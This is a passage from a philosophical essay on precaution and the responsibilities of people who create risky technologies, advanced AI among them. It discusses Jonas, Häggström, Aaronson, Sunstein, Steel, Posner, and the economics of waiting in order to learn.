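The imperative Jonas proposes is about a narrower kind of harm than the effects of lasting change in general. It would be absurd if it required restraint before every lasting change. Printing was about as irreversible as a technology can be, and Johannes Gutenberg could not have foreseen the religious conflicts it would help to inflame, but few people would say he should have kept his press to himself.

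Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. This is a test of consistency, and Jonas points out that a generation could pass it while using up the earth, since there is no contradiction in wanting a good life now and no humanity afterwards. He therefore adds his own imperative, that people should act so that the effects of what they do "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". It concerns the real effects of people's combined actions, rather than the hypothetical case in which everyone does the same.

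Gutenberg passes this test easily. The word "genuine" is difficult because Jonas worried about more than extinction. He discusses drugs and brain implants that control behaviour, the genetic redesign of future people, and even the abolition of death, which he feared would leave a world of old people with no young ones to see it afresh. A precautionary rule with such a broad damage condition would give creators special duties about almost any deep change in how people live. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) notes that Bostrom, who favours using technology to enhance human beings, has criticized Jonas as a conservative. Applied to AI, the imperative is clearest when the threat is extinction, and much less clear when the worry is that people will come to rely on machines for most of their thinking.

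### Fear as a guide

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), Jonas added a method he called the heuristics of fear. He observed that people often learn what they value by imagining its loss, so he argued that they should use the best available science to picture the long-term harm a technology might do. They must also make themselves care about that harm, which takes effort because the victims are strangers who do not yet exist. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) contrasts this fear, which people have to cultivate, with the fear of violent death in Thomas Hobbes's philosophy, which needs no encouragement. Jonas thought a novel like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could help people cultivate it.

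Jonas also concluded from this that when people have predictions of both disaster and great benefit, they should give the disaster more weight, because the stakes are enormous and the predictions are unreliable. Above all, nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". This rule resembles maximin, but it applies even when there is much to gain. Jonas thought a statesman could stake his whole nation to avert something terrible, as in a defensive war, but not to bring about an improvement, and that nobody could stake humanity for any reason.

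Jonas's model for this kind of responsibility is a parent with a newborn child. The baby never agreed to be born, cannot survive without care and has nothing to offer in return. Its parents brought it into existence and have almost complete power over it. Jonas thinks anyone who looks at a newborn can see that somebody ought to look after it, without needing a contract or a theory of rights. The makers of a powerful technology are in a similar position toward later generations, who will have to live with the result and cannot bargain over it.

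The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a baby exists and can make its needs known, while the people of the year 2300 do not exist yet and never will if humanity dies out first. Jonas answers that the duty does not depend on the rights of particular future people. As Franzini Tibaldeo explains, he held that humanity's first duty is to go on existing, because without human beings there would be no responsibility in the world. This rests on the metaphysical claim that a world with purposes in it is better than one without. Jonas admitted in an endnote, which Dinneen discusses, that this claim exploits a preference people already have. A determined pessimist could reject it. But most people who worry about extinction don't need the metaphysics, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough to worry.

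A more practical objection, which Jonas expected, is that so much fear would paralyse people. He wanted "guarded progress", not an end to progress, and he thought fear should give people the courage to protect what is vulnerable. He conceded that his emphasis was one-sided and defended it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to. This is a sensible attitude, but it does not tell a company whether to release a product. Like Taleb's rule against ruin, an absolute ban on gambling with humanity needs a threshold below which a risk does not count, and Jonas gave none.

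He was also too generous to people who raise false alarms. According to Dinneen, he thought it very unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster fails to arrive, because they gave the warning to prevent it. This is fair if people heeded the warning, as governments did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If nobody changed anything and the disaster still did not come, the alarmists were wrong, and people have good reason to trust them less next time.

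The most serious charge against Jonas is that he made a case for authoritarian rule. He wrote that an ecological emergency might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", wondered whether a sobered Marxism would inspire sacrifice better than liberal democracy, and considered whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good. The political scientist Kerry Whiteside concluded that authoritarianism follows from Jonas's reasoning, since most people cannot understand the science and will not limit themselves voluntarily. Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as another use of fear, intended to make people restrain themselves while they still could. Franzini Tibaldeo also reads them as a provocation.

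This reading is charitable, since Jonas also wrote that the solution lay in austerity, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". A better defence is that his imperative does not by itself require a tyrant. Any rule against a common danger, such as a building code, involves some compulsion, and how much depends on whom it has to bind. Jonas was thinking mainly of consumption and population growth, which involve the daily habits of billions of people. A rule about the most advanced AI systems would at present directly bind only a few companies, although it would have to reach further if such systems became cheap to build.

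### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, neither cites Jonas nor relies on his metaphysics. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* begins with a passenger in a taxi with his two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the impatient driver asks whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

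Häggström compares this with the position of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The paper is dated 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released the language model GPT-5. Altman hoped to give millions of customers a useful product, and Häggström weighs that benefit against the chance that an AI system will take control of the world from humans and perhaps kill them all. GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe, but this hardly answers his argument, because a driver who lands the jump safely was still reckless to attempt it.

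Häggström sees three differences between the cases, and believes that each of them gives Altman a greater obligation to hold back than the driver has:

- **Probability.** The passenger knows that the chance of a crash is 1%. Nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model.
- **Stakes.** The taxi driver risks four lives to save five minutes. An AI company risks eight billion lives, and the rest of the biosphere, for benefits that may also be very large.
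- **Permission.** The driver asks his passengers. Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives are at risk.

An unknown probability supports restraint only if it could well be substantial, and this one might be far above or far below 1%. The difference in stakes helps Häggström's argument less than he suggests, because the possible benefit grows along with the possible loss. For someone with forty years left, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by about five months. Saving five minutes is trivial by comparison, but a technology that gave everyone another healthy year would more than make up for the loss. A reader of Häggström's newsletter went further and wrote that a 99% chance of good thousand-year lives for all current and future generations would be worth a 1% risk of extinction.

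Anyone who rejects that bargain has to consider more than each living person's gains and losses. One further consideration is the loss of all later generations if the gamble fails. Häggström has some sympathy for this argument but considers it an impractical detour when AI may threaten people who are alive now. A second consideration is that nobody is entitled to make such a bargain on other people's behalf. Permission therefore matters more to his case than the taxi story suggests, since the driver's offer would be a bad deal whether or not he asked permission.

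### How much risk is acceptable

Häggström would accept a very small risk. He would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10^−30 chance of a fatal accident, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. He thinks even the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is greater than 10^−30, given that a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. So some level of risk above 10^−30 must be acceptable, and Jonas did not include a threshold of this kind.

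Expected deaths suggest that the acceptable risk should be very low. If a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. One of Bostrom's cautious estimates is that 10^16 people might live on Earth in the future, and including them raises the expected deaths to ten billion. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 very seriously but does not base his judgment on it alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd conclusions. Under some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even a 10^−30 risk means trillions of expected deaths, so nobody could justify crossing a street.

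The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed in 2023 that each person decide how large a chance of human extinction from AI they would accept. He called this number the person's Faust parameter and put his own at 2%. He would not consider a smaller risk reason enough to halt AI development. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save it from them.

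A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so whether it is acceptable depends heavily on how much advanced AI would reduce other dangers. If AI removed dangers that together carried a 3% chance of extinction, accepting a 2% chance from AI would make humanity safer. If it removed only a 0.1% chance, the same choice would be very hard to defend as a way of protecting humanity. Much of the disagreement about the right Faust parameter is therefore about facts, even though Aaronson left the number to individual judgement. The parameter also has to cover AI development as a whole, not each new model separately, because the risks accumulate.

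A Faust parameter is also different from an estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that he was not fully convinced by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson said that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and that the least he could do was update his views. He could raise his estimate of the danger and still accept a risk of up to 2%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the danger at 10 to 25% in 2023, according to Häggström. Amodei went on building AI even though his estimate was at least five times Aaronson's limit.

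Häggström does not say how much risk he would accept, only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. The reader who liked the 1% gamble asked where this estimate came from and could not remember seeing a calculation for it in his work. This is a real gap, but Häggström does not rely entirely on the estimate, because he wants developers to demonstrate before release that the risk is small. This is in effect a strong precautionary rule that puts the burden of proof on the creator. He does not think developers' current safety tests can meet that burden.

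### Consent to a risk that others impose

The informed consent that a surgeon needs from a patient before a risky operation does not transfer easily to a company that endangers the whole world. Häggström at first finds it plausible to require such consent, but he recognises a difficulty raised by Hansson, the philosopher who used the dying lake to illustrate uncertainty. If every person has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, and nobody could ever build a dam or a motorway. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, so they have not given informed consent.

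Häggström's alternative is a collective decision, made through elections where AI is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that no such process existed, although he thought polls showed a silent majority for slowing down, at least in the West. His critical reader warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted, and added that people had made most of the great decisions in history without asking anyone's consent. That is true, but the same reasoning would also excuse many injustices.

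It is harder to say who should vote. American voters could give American companies permission, but the risk would fall equally on Brazilians and Indians. Children cannot vote anywhere, and Jonas remarked that the unborn have no lobby in representative government. He would not have let even a well-informed majority gamble with humanity, so a vote that satisfied Häggström might not satisfy him.

Hansson has elsewhere proposed a standard between giving everyone a veto and giving them no say. Under this standard, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic roughly meets the standard. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, but almost everyone benefits from roads, and many pedestrians drive too. AI development does worse, because a few companies impose a risk that everyone bears. It would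 come closer if the benefits reached most people and outsiders had some control over the risk.

### Many contributors

Jonas was vague about who has the heightened duty. He wrote that what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed", and he addressed his imperative to public policy, not private conduct. This makes sense for many environmental harms. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, Tiarsmith's doctoral thesis on Jonas, concentrates on the combined effects of everyone's use of technology, to which any one driver or farmer adds almost nothing. But Jonas's focus on the aggregate also allows an individual engineer to conclude that the duty belongs to someone else.

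Advanced AI has many contributors too, including researchers, investors, chip makers and paying customers, but only a few companies build the most capable systems. A small number of executives at each company decide what to train and release, so Häggström can direct his argument at one man. Sharing the duty among several people does not reduce it for any of them. If five people push a car over a cliff, each is responsible for the loss of the whole car. The duty grows with power, so customers and junior engineers, who have much less influence, have less of it, though an engineer who finds a serious danger should still speak up. Executives often say that someone else would build the technology anyway, and Häggström answers that this may explain their actions but does not excuse them.

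### Duties to the thing created

Parents have duties to their child, and some philosophers think that the makers of AI may have duties to their systems. If an AI system could suffer, a company running millions of copies might cause an enormous amount of suffering. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on developing AI that might be conscious. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) compares this with a milder precautionary principle requiring low-cost protections for any system with a significant chance of being sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. He argues that uncertainty makes both proposals unworkable. Nobody can confidently estimate how likely a machine is to be conscious, so officials could not tell when to start requiring the protections. A moratorium on doubtful cases would be no easier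 to apply, because some experts confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models and others do not.

McClelland suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so people can know that sharks do not experience colour without deciding whether they are conscious. In the same way, a system without good or bad states cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland would have developers avoid building systems that have such states. They are hard to detect, since a language model may only be imitating the feelings in its training data, but he expects ordinary research to make progress on detecting them, though not on detecting consciousness. He admits that his rule could mean giving up a lot if advanced AI turns out to need such states, and leaves critics to show that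 it does. This seems too relaxed, because he also says that on some theories a very large number of machines might have them.

### Harm from holding back

People who withhold a technology can also do harm, which a special duty for creators can obscure. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. Forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding them under surgical drapes during use. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of standard medical practice. By contrast, after its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt in 1959, Volvo let other manufacturers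 use the patent for free, and the design has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technologies, including AI. Jonas's model of parental responsibility partly supports this claim. Parents who let a baby starve are guilty even if they took no action to harm it. If creators resemble parents, they are responsible for the help they withhold as well as the harm they cause.

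But the Chamberlens had an instrument that worked, and its dangers fell mainly on the patients it might save. Nobody yet has a safe superintelligence to withhold, and an unsafe one would endanger people who never asked for its help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also limit their claim to technologies that people can expect to create enormous value, so it cannot show that a dangerous technology is worth building. The claim matters more if the danger turns out to be small or developers learn to control it. Those who insisted on further delay would then owe an explanation to the people it could have saved.

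## The objection that precaution has risks of its own

The Chamberlens harmed people by keeping their forceps secret, and any rule that holds back a useful technology may also harm people. Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, built the best-known objection to precaution on this point, first in the article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and then in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Many other critics object instead that the principle is expensive.

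### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle. He calls them truisms, though useful ones when a company demands unambiguous proof of harm before anyone regulates it. He objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To be fair to the rule's supporters, he assumes it covers only risks with some minimal scientific plausibility.

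In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". Suppose a new drug might injure patients. The principle requires regulators to hold it back until the trials are complete. But if the drug works, some patients will die while they wait, so holding it back is also a possible risk to health, and the principle forbids it. Shorter trials carry some of each risk, so the principle forbids them as well.

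Regulation causes harm through lost benefits, as with the drug, and also by creating substitute risks. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some asbestos substitutes also cause cancer. Ground-level ozone appears to harm health but also to protect against cataracts and skin cancer, so the rule seems to require both strict limits on it and none. Sunstein adds that very large expenditures are associated with worse health, which would make almost any costly regulation a health risk.

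It can even be unclear which assumption is the cautious one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumes by default that a toxic substance does harm in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. But some evidence, which toxicologists dispute, suggests that certain poisons are beneficial in very small amounts. If they are, the EPA's assumption would lead to more deaths.

### Arsenic in drinking water

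In 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration tried to cut the limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Sunstein reports that the change would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives, which comes to between $1.8 million and $40 million per life. The EPA then valued a life at about $6 million, so the rule could have been either a bargain or a waste.

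There was also a substitute risk. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA under George W. Bush, said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close in places where it occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more, and that residents then dug wells with worse water.

Suppose a town's supply contains 50 parts per billion and its wells would contain 700. The new limit lowers exposure by 40 parts per billion for everyone who stays on the town supply and raises it by 650 for everyone who switches to a well. If harm is proportional to dose, the rule does more harm than good once about 6% of residents switch.

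A strong precautionary rule forbids both limits, because either might kill people. Officials need to estimate how many households will switch and should also look for a third option, such as helping small water companies pay for treatment. Whitman suspended the new limit for review and eventually kept it.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that many people find a strong precautionary principle useful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. *Laws of Fear* traces this to several habits of mind. People are loss averse, meaning that a loss bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them, so they worry more about the patient a new drug injures than about the one it would have saved. They tend to believe that nature is benign, although natural substances such as arsenic in well water can be poisonous. They overestimate dangers that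 come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and pay little attention to those that don't, such as heat waves. They also forget that a regulation can have effects elsewhere.

People also tend to react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 fine, the amounts were $1 and $18. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that ignoring probability leads people to exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures and to overreact.

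Sunstein recognizes that some caution about unlikely disasters is reasonable. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs 20 cents less on average, and a government may reasonably share their attitude. But this does not justify the strong principle, because regulations can also carry a small chance of disaster.

The philosopher Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, gives a simpler explanation. People use the usual versions of the principle to assess one proposed activity without comparing alternatives. They apply the principle to the activity, conclude that a precaution is needed, and don't think to apply the principle to the precaution.

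These explanations show why someone might overlook a risk, but the risk people do notice may still be large. Biases can also favour going ahead. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, points out that the profits from selling an AI product now are much more tangible than a disaster that may never come.

### Opposite catastrophes

A defender of precaution could give up the strong rule for drugs and drinking water but keep it for catastrophes. Neil Manson argues against this in the 2002 paper that set out his three-part structure. He compares a rule against anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because they give up little by believing and the reward may be infinite. The standard objection is that there are many possible gods. In Clarke's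 example, Thor might exist and reward only those who believe in no other god. Pascal's reasoning then supports both believing in God and not believing in him.

In the same way, anyone can imagine a catastrophe that results from the precaution. Manson's example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Climate change might be disastrous, but steep cuts might cause a depression, then chaos, and then a dictatorship in the United States. Clarke argued in 2005 that proposals to halt research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering have the same flaw. Superintelligence might exterminate humanity, but so might an asteroid that perhaps only superintelligence could have deflected. He concluded that any version of the principle strong enough to support a halt contradicts itself.

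John Weckert and Jim Moor tried to break the tie with a distinction from moral philosophy. The duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them, so causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Clarke replies that the duties on both sides are sometimes of the same kind. The American government, for example, would be partly responsible both for the warming and for any unrest that followed the cuts. Clarke also argues that the duty not to harm is not always stronger. Most people would knock out a well-meaning bystander with a rock if that were the only way to stop him from accidentally setting off a bomb.

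Clarke is right that the distinction can't settle every case, but it has some force for AI. A company that built a system that killed everyone would have done something much worse than one that failed to invent an asteroid defence.

A better reply is that the two catastrophes cancel out only if they are about equally likely and equally bad. Pascal's wager fails because he has no evidence favouring one god over another, but with technologies there is usually some evidence that one catastrophe is more likely than the other. Physicists can explain how carbon dioxide warms the planet, whereas emission cuts would lead to dictatorship only through several doubtful steps. Manson's argument therefore defeats any rule that treats the bare possibility of catastrophe as enough to justify precaution, but Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic already excludes such rules. The reply is less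 decisive for AI, because both the danger and the rescue depend on the abilities of systems that do not yet exist.

### Posner's cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, preferred weighing the opposing risks against each other to adopting a precautionary principle. He wanted governments to compare the expected loss from each catastrophe with the cost of preventing it. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he worried that people give too little attention to disasters because it takes effort to imagine something that has never happened, which is nearly the reverse of Sunstein's concern.

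Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure, so removing a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would be worth $600 million a year. Where nobody knows the probability, he suggested working backwards from what governments already spend. If they spend $6 million a year to eliminate the danger, they are behaving as if its annual probability were about one in 100 million. Experts who can't estimate the probability may still be able to say that one in 100 million is far too low.

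He also suggested sorting levels of spending by whether they are justified on every reasonable estimate of the risk, on some, or on none. Governments can adopt the first group and reject the last while they argue about the rest. Sunstein recommends something similar in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it without waiting for probabilities.

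Posner's method compares the options, so it cannot forbid all of them, but its results for AI vary enormously with the probability assumed. New Humanist, a British magazine, cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. If the whole 5% were the chance of extinction, which Posner values at $600 trillion, removing the danger would be worth $30 trillion. A sceptic who put the chance at 0.01% would pay only $60 billion. The expert and the sceptic would both support safety research and testing, which cost much less than either sum, but they could easily disagree about a halt lasting many years. Posner's valuation is also contestable, since it gives almost no weight to later generations.

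### Sunstein's narrower principles

Sunstein never thought that governments should ignore catastrophes. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he tried to keep what was sensible in the idea, starting with catastrophic risks, then irreversible harms and margins of safety. He developed two separate principles in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007).

The first principle covers catastrophic harm. Officials should take full account of a disaster's expected harm, including knock-on effects, even when the disaster is improbable. Losing 200 million people would be more than a thousand times as bad as losing 200,000, because the society around them would probably collapse too. Officials may also pay extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. Where nobody can assign probabilities, they may sometimes follow maximin, which means choosing the option with the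 least bad worst case. The second principle covers irreversible harm and supports paying extra to keep options open. Both principles require officials to weigh the precaution's downsides, including any catastrophe it might cause, so neither gives the contradictory instructions that Sunstein found in the strong version.

Sunstein defends maximin more directly in his 2024 essay. Economists often say that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow it. He answers that this assumes the chooser can assign probabilities, but maximin is meant for situations where nobody can. He then asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out as well as 10 or as badly as −5, and another as well as 15 or as badly as −6. Maximin selects the first. This is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is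 a matter of life and death. It is foolish if that difference is trivial and the extra 5 at the top is worth a lot. People can often make that comparison without any probabilities.

AI seems to be one of the cases Sunstein has in mind. He asks whether the chance that it will do horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. But he objects to the benefits lost under Gardiner's principle, and also warns that eliminating a worst case can create new uncertain dangers, as restricting AI might. He doesn't settle the matter, and describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

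### Steel's test of proportionality

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel answers the charge of incoherence by restricting which precautions the principle can recommend. His requirement of proportionality is that a precaution be both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also rule it out. It is efficient if it costs the least of the consistent precautions that would work.

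Suppose the version of the precautionary principle applied to arsenic requires officials to act on good evidence of serious harm to health. If there is good evidence that a tighter limit would drive many people to worse wells, this version rules out tightening the limit alone. It would still allow a tighter limit combined with grants to small water companies, because then few people would switch. If several such schemes would work, efficiency requires officials to choose the cheapest.

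The test also deals with Manson's example. A version of the principle triggered by any conceivable catastrophe would forbid both warming and emission cuts, but one that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism would recommend a gradually rising carbon tax, since nobody has described a plausible route from such a tax to a catastrophe. When no precaution passes the test, Steel would require better evidence or a graver harm until one does.

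This leaves a lot of discretion to whoever makes the adjustment. A government that disliked a precaution could set the evidence threshold low enough for some remote side effect to exclude it. Steel limits this discretion by also requiring that the chosen version not let scientific uncertainty become a reason for doing nothing about a serious threat. The consistency test also has a gap, because it considers only harms that meet the version's own damage condition. If that condition is human extinction, a precaution that killed a million people would pass. Efficiency would favour a less harmful precaution if one existed, but otherwise the principle would still recommend that one. Some people will think this is right when the alternative is extinction, though Posner would first want to know how probable extinction was.

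### Which versions survive

| Version | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit whatever might possibly cause a catastrophe | No | The prohibition might possibly cause one too |
| World Charter for Nature, 11(b): no activity until people fully understand its potential adverse effects | No, if it covers regulation as well | Nobody fully understands the effects of stopping either |
| Wingspread | Depends on the burden of proof | Proof of zero risk is impossible, but proof that benefits exceed dangers is not |
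| Rio, Principle 15 | Yes | It only excludes one argument for delay |
| European Commission | Yes | Officials examine the costs of acting and of not acting |
| Taleb's rule against ruin | Only where holding back carries no credible risk of ruin | Otherwise it forbids both |
| Gardiner's principle | Yes, in few cases | It compares options, but only where people care little about the gains |

Clarke makes the point about Wingspread. He also thinks Gardiner's version escapes the paradox but applies to very little as a result. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, argue that the crops won't feed everyone, not that feeding everyone matters little.

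In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson went further and offered a formal proof that no version of the principle could work as a decision rule, because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) disputes this in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*. One of Peterson's premises is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can always make up for a worse outlook in the non-fatal cases. Boyer-Kassem objects that certain losses may not be comparable in this way.

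Sunstein's paradox also requires a rule general enough to apply to regulators. Medicine licensing laws put a heavy burden of proof on drug companies without contradicting themselves, because they cover a specific activity and don't require the agency to prove that its own delays are safe. A law against training very large AI systems until their developers show them to be safe would be equally coherent. It might still be a bad law, because the delay might do more harm than it prevented, but critics would need evidence about AI as well as logic to show that.

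### The objection applied to AI

Ethics Unwrapped applied Sunstein's criticisms to AI in a post from about early 2025 and found the principle of little help. It argued that AI plainly threatens serious harm, but that experts disagree so much that it is unclear whether anyone knows enough to trigger a precautionary rule. Slowing AI would also sacrifice benefits such as faster vaccine development. Ethics Unwrapped still concedes that "better safe than sorry" is not bad advice when experts talk of an apocalypse. Lawfare, a website on law and security, draws a firmer conclusion from the same uncertainty, calling AI a prime example of a technology that justifies a maximin strategy because waiting for reliable numbers could mean waiting too long. That conclusion holds only if the worst case under regulation is clearly better than the worst case without it.

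A 2025 article in *New Humanist* gives a reason to doubt this. It warns that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It argues that AI laws should be limited in scope, open to challenge and reversible, and it criticizes the EU's AI Act for lacking clauses that would make it expire unless renewed. Such a loss of freedom is a more credible opposite catastrophe than an asteroid, because governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency. It would also be hard to exclude under Steel's test if the damage condition were broad. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh counts a widespread loss of human autonomy as an existential threat from AI. On that definition, a ban that required permanent surveillance of everyone with a computer could also be an existential threat, though a licensing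 rule for the few companies that train the largest models would fall far short of one.

Other critics would do without general precaution. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that lawmakers designed their risk rules for an older kind of AI and should regulate language models case by case, according to how people use them. That approach suits a faulty medical chatbot, but it offers little protection against a system that is dangerous whatever its intended use. In a debate on banning superintelligence that the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted, the policy writer Dean Ball suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. He may be right about release, but this assumes that the danger would be apparent beforehand and that the model could do no serious harm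 while inside the company.

The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. Under the innovation principle, which industry groups favour, regulators should consider how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that weak versions of both principles are compatible, because both require regulators to consider the harm from wrongly blocking a technology and the harm from wrongly allowing it. If one harm is much larger than the other, the decision is easy. If they are closer, regulators should let developers test the technology for a limited time and on a limited scale, and monitor the results. This works for most AI products, where a failed test harms few people, but testing a system capable of escaping its makers' control might itself be irreversible.

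## Waiting in order to learn: the economic argument

Regulators gain from limited trials of a technology only if they learn something from them and can still change their minds. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to put a value on that chance in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. When nobody can undo a decision and better information is on the way, going ahead destroys the chance to decide later with more knowledge, a loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Even someone who cares only about expected value should therefore sometimes wait, since the argument doesn't depend on maximin, a special duty of creators, or a dislike of risk.

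### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher were writing about wild land. A government that preserves it can still develop it later, but cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. Suppose the government leaves it standing for now. Clearing it later is worth 140, whatever researchers find in the meantime. Preserving it is worth 320 in all if they find valuable genetic material in the forest, but only 60 if they find little.

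If the two findings are equally likely, a government can expect a value of 230 if it waits and then picks the better option, but only 190 if it commits today to preserving the forest forever. Clearing the forest now is therefore the best choice only if it is worth more than 230, but a standard cost-benefit analysis would approve it at any value above 190.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way quasi-option value. They measure it as the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two immediate commitments. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the mathematics. Let B(1) be the future benefit of having the project and B(0) the future benefit of not having it, both uncertain today, and let E stand for the average over all the possibilities. Keeping the choice open until the facts are in is then worth an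 extra

E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The first term is the average result of choosing the better option in each case. The second is the result of choosing one option today for every case. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

Fisher shows that the same formula applies to a firm deciding when to build a factory whose product may rise or fall in price. He stresses that waiting has value only because the firm learns about the price in the meantime.

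### A worked example

Suppose a company can build a new technology now and earn 10 immediately. Later, it will either earn another 100 if the technology is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, or lose 1,000 if it is dangerous, which has a probability of 0.1. The expected value of building now is 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = 0, the same as never building.

Now suppose the company can wait until it knows whether the technology is safe. It gives up the early 10, then builds the technology if it is safe and abandons it if not. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Since building now and never building are both worth 0, the quasi-option value is also 90.

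Research seldom finds every danger. If waiting exposes the danger only half the time, there is a 5% chance that the technology is dangerous and nobody notices. The expected value of waiting falls to 90 − (0.05 × 1,000) = 40. The company should still wait, but even after a clean result, the chance that the technology is dangerous is about 5.3%.

| Chance that waiting exposes the danger | Expected value of waiting |
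|---|---|
| 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 0% | 0, because the company does best never to build |

The last row also describes a danger that people can discover only by building, so the company learns nothing by waiting. If it builds in the end, it has lost the early 10 for no reason, and the later decision has an expected value of −10. The OECD likewise says that delay has no benefit if it can't resolve the ignorance. A permanent ban might still be right, but it would need a different justification, such as Taleb's argument about ruin.

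The example also depends on irreversibility. If the company could withdraw a dangerous technology before it did any harm, building now would be worth 10 + 90 = 100, which is better than waiting. The company could also look for a trial that is informative but small enough that it could survive a failure. Whether advanced AI allows such trials is an empirical question.

### How much waiting is worth in practice

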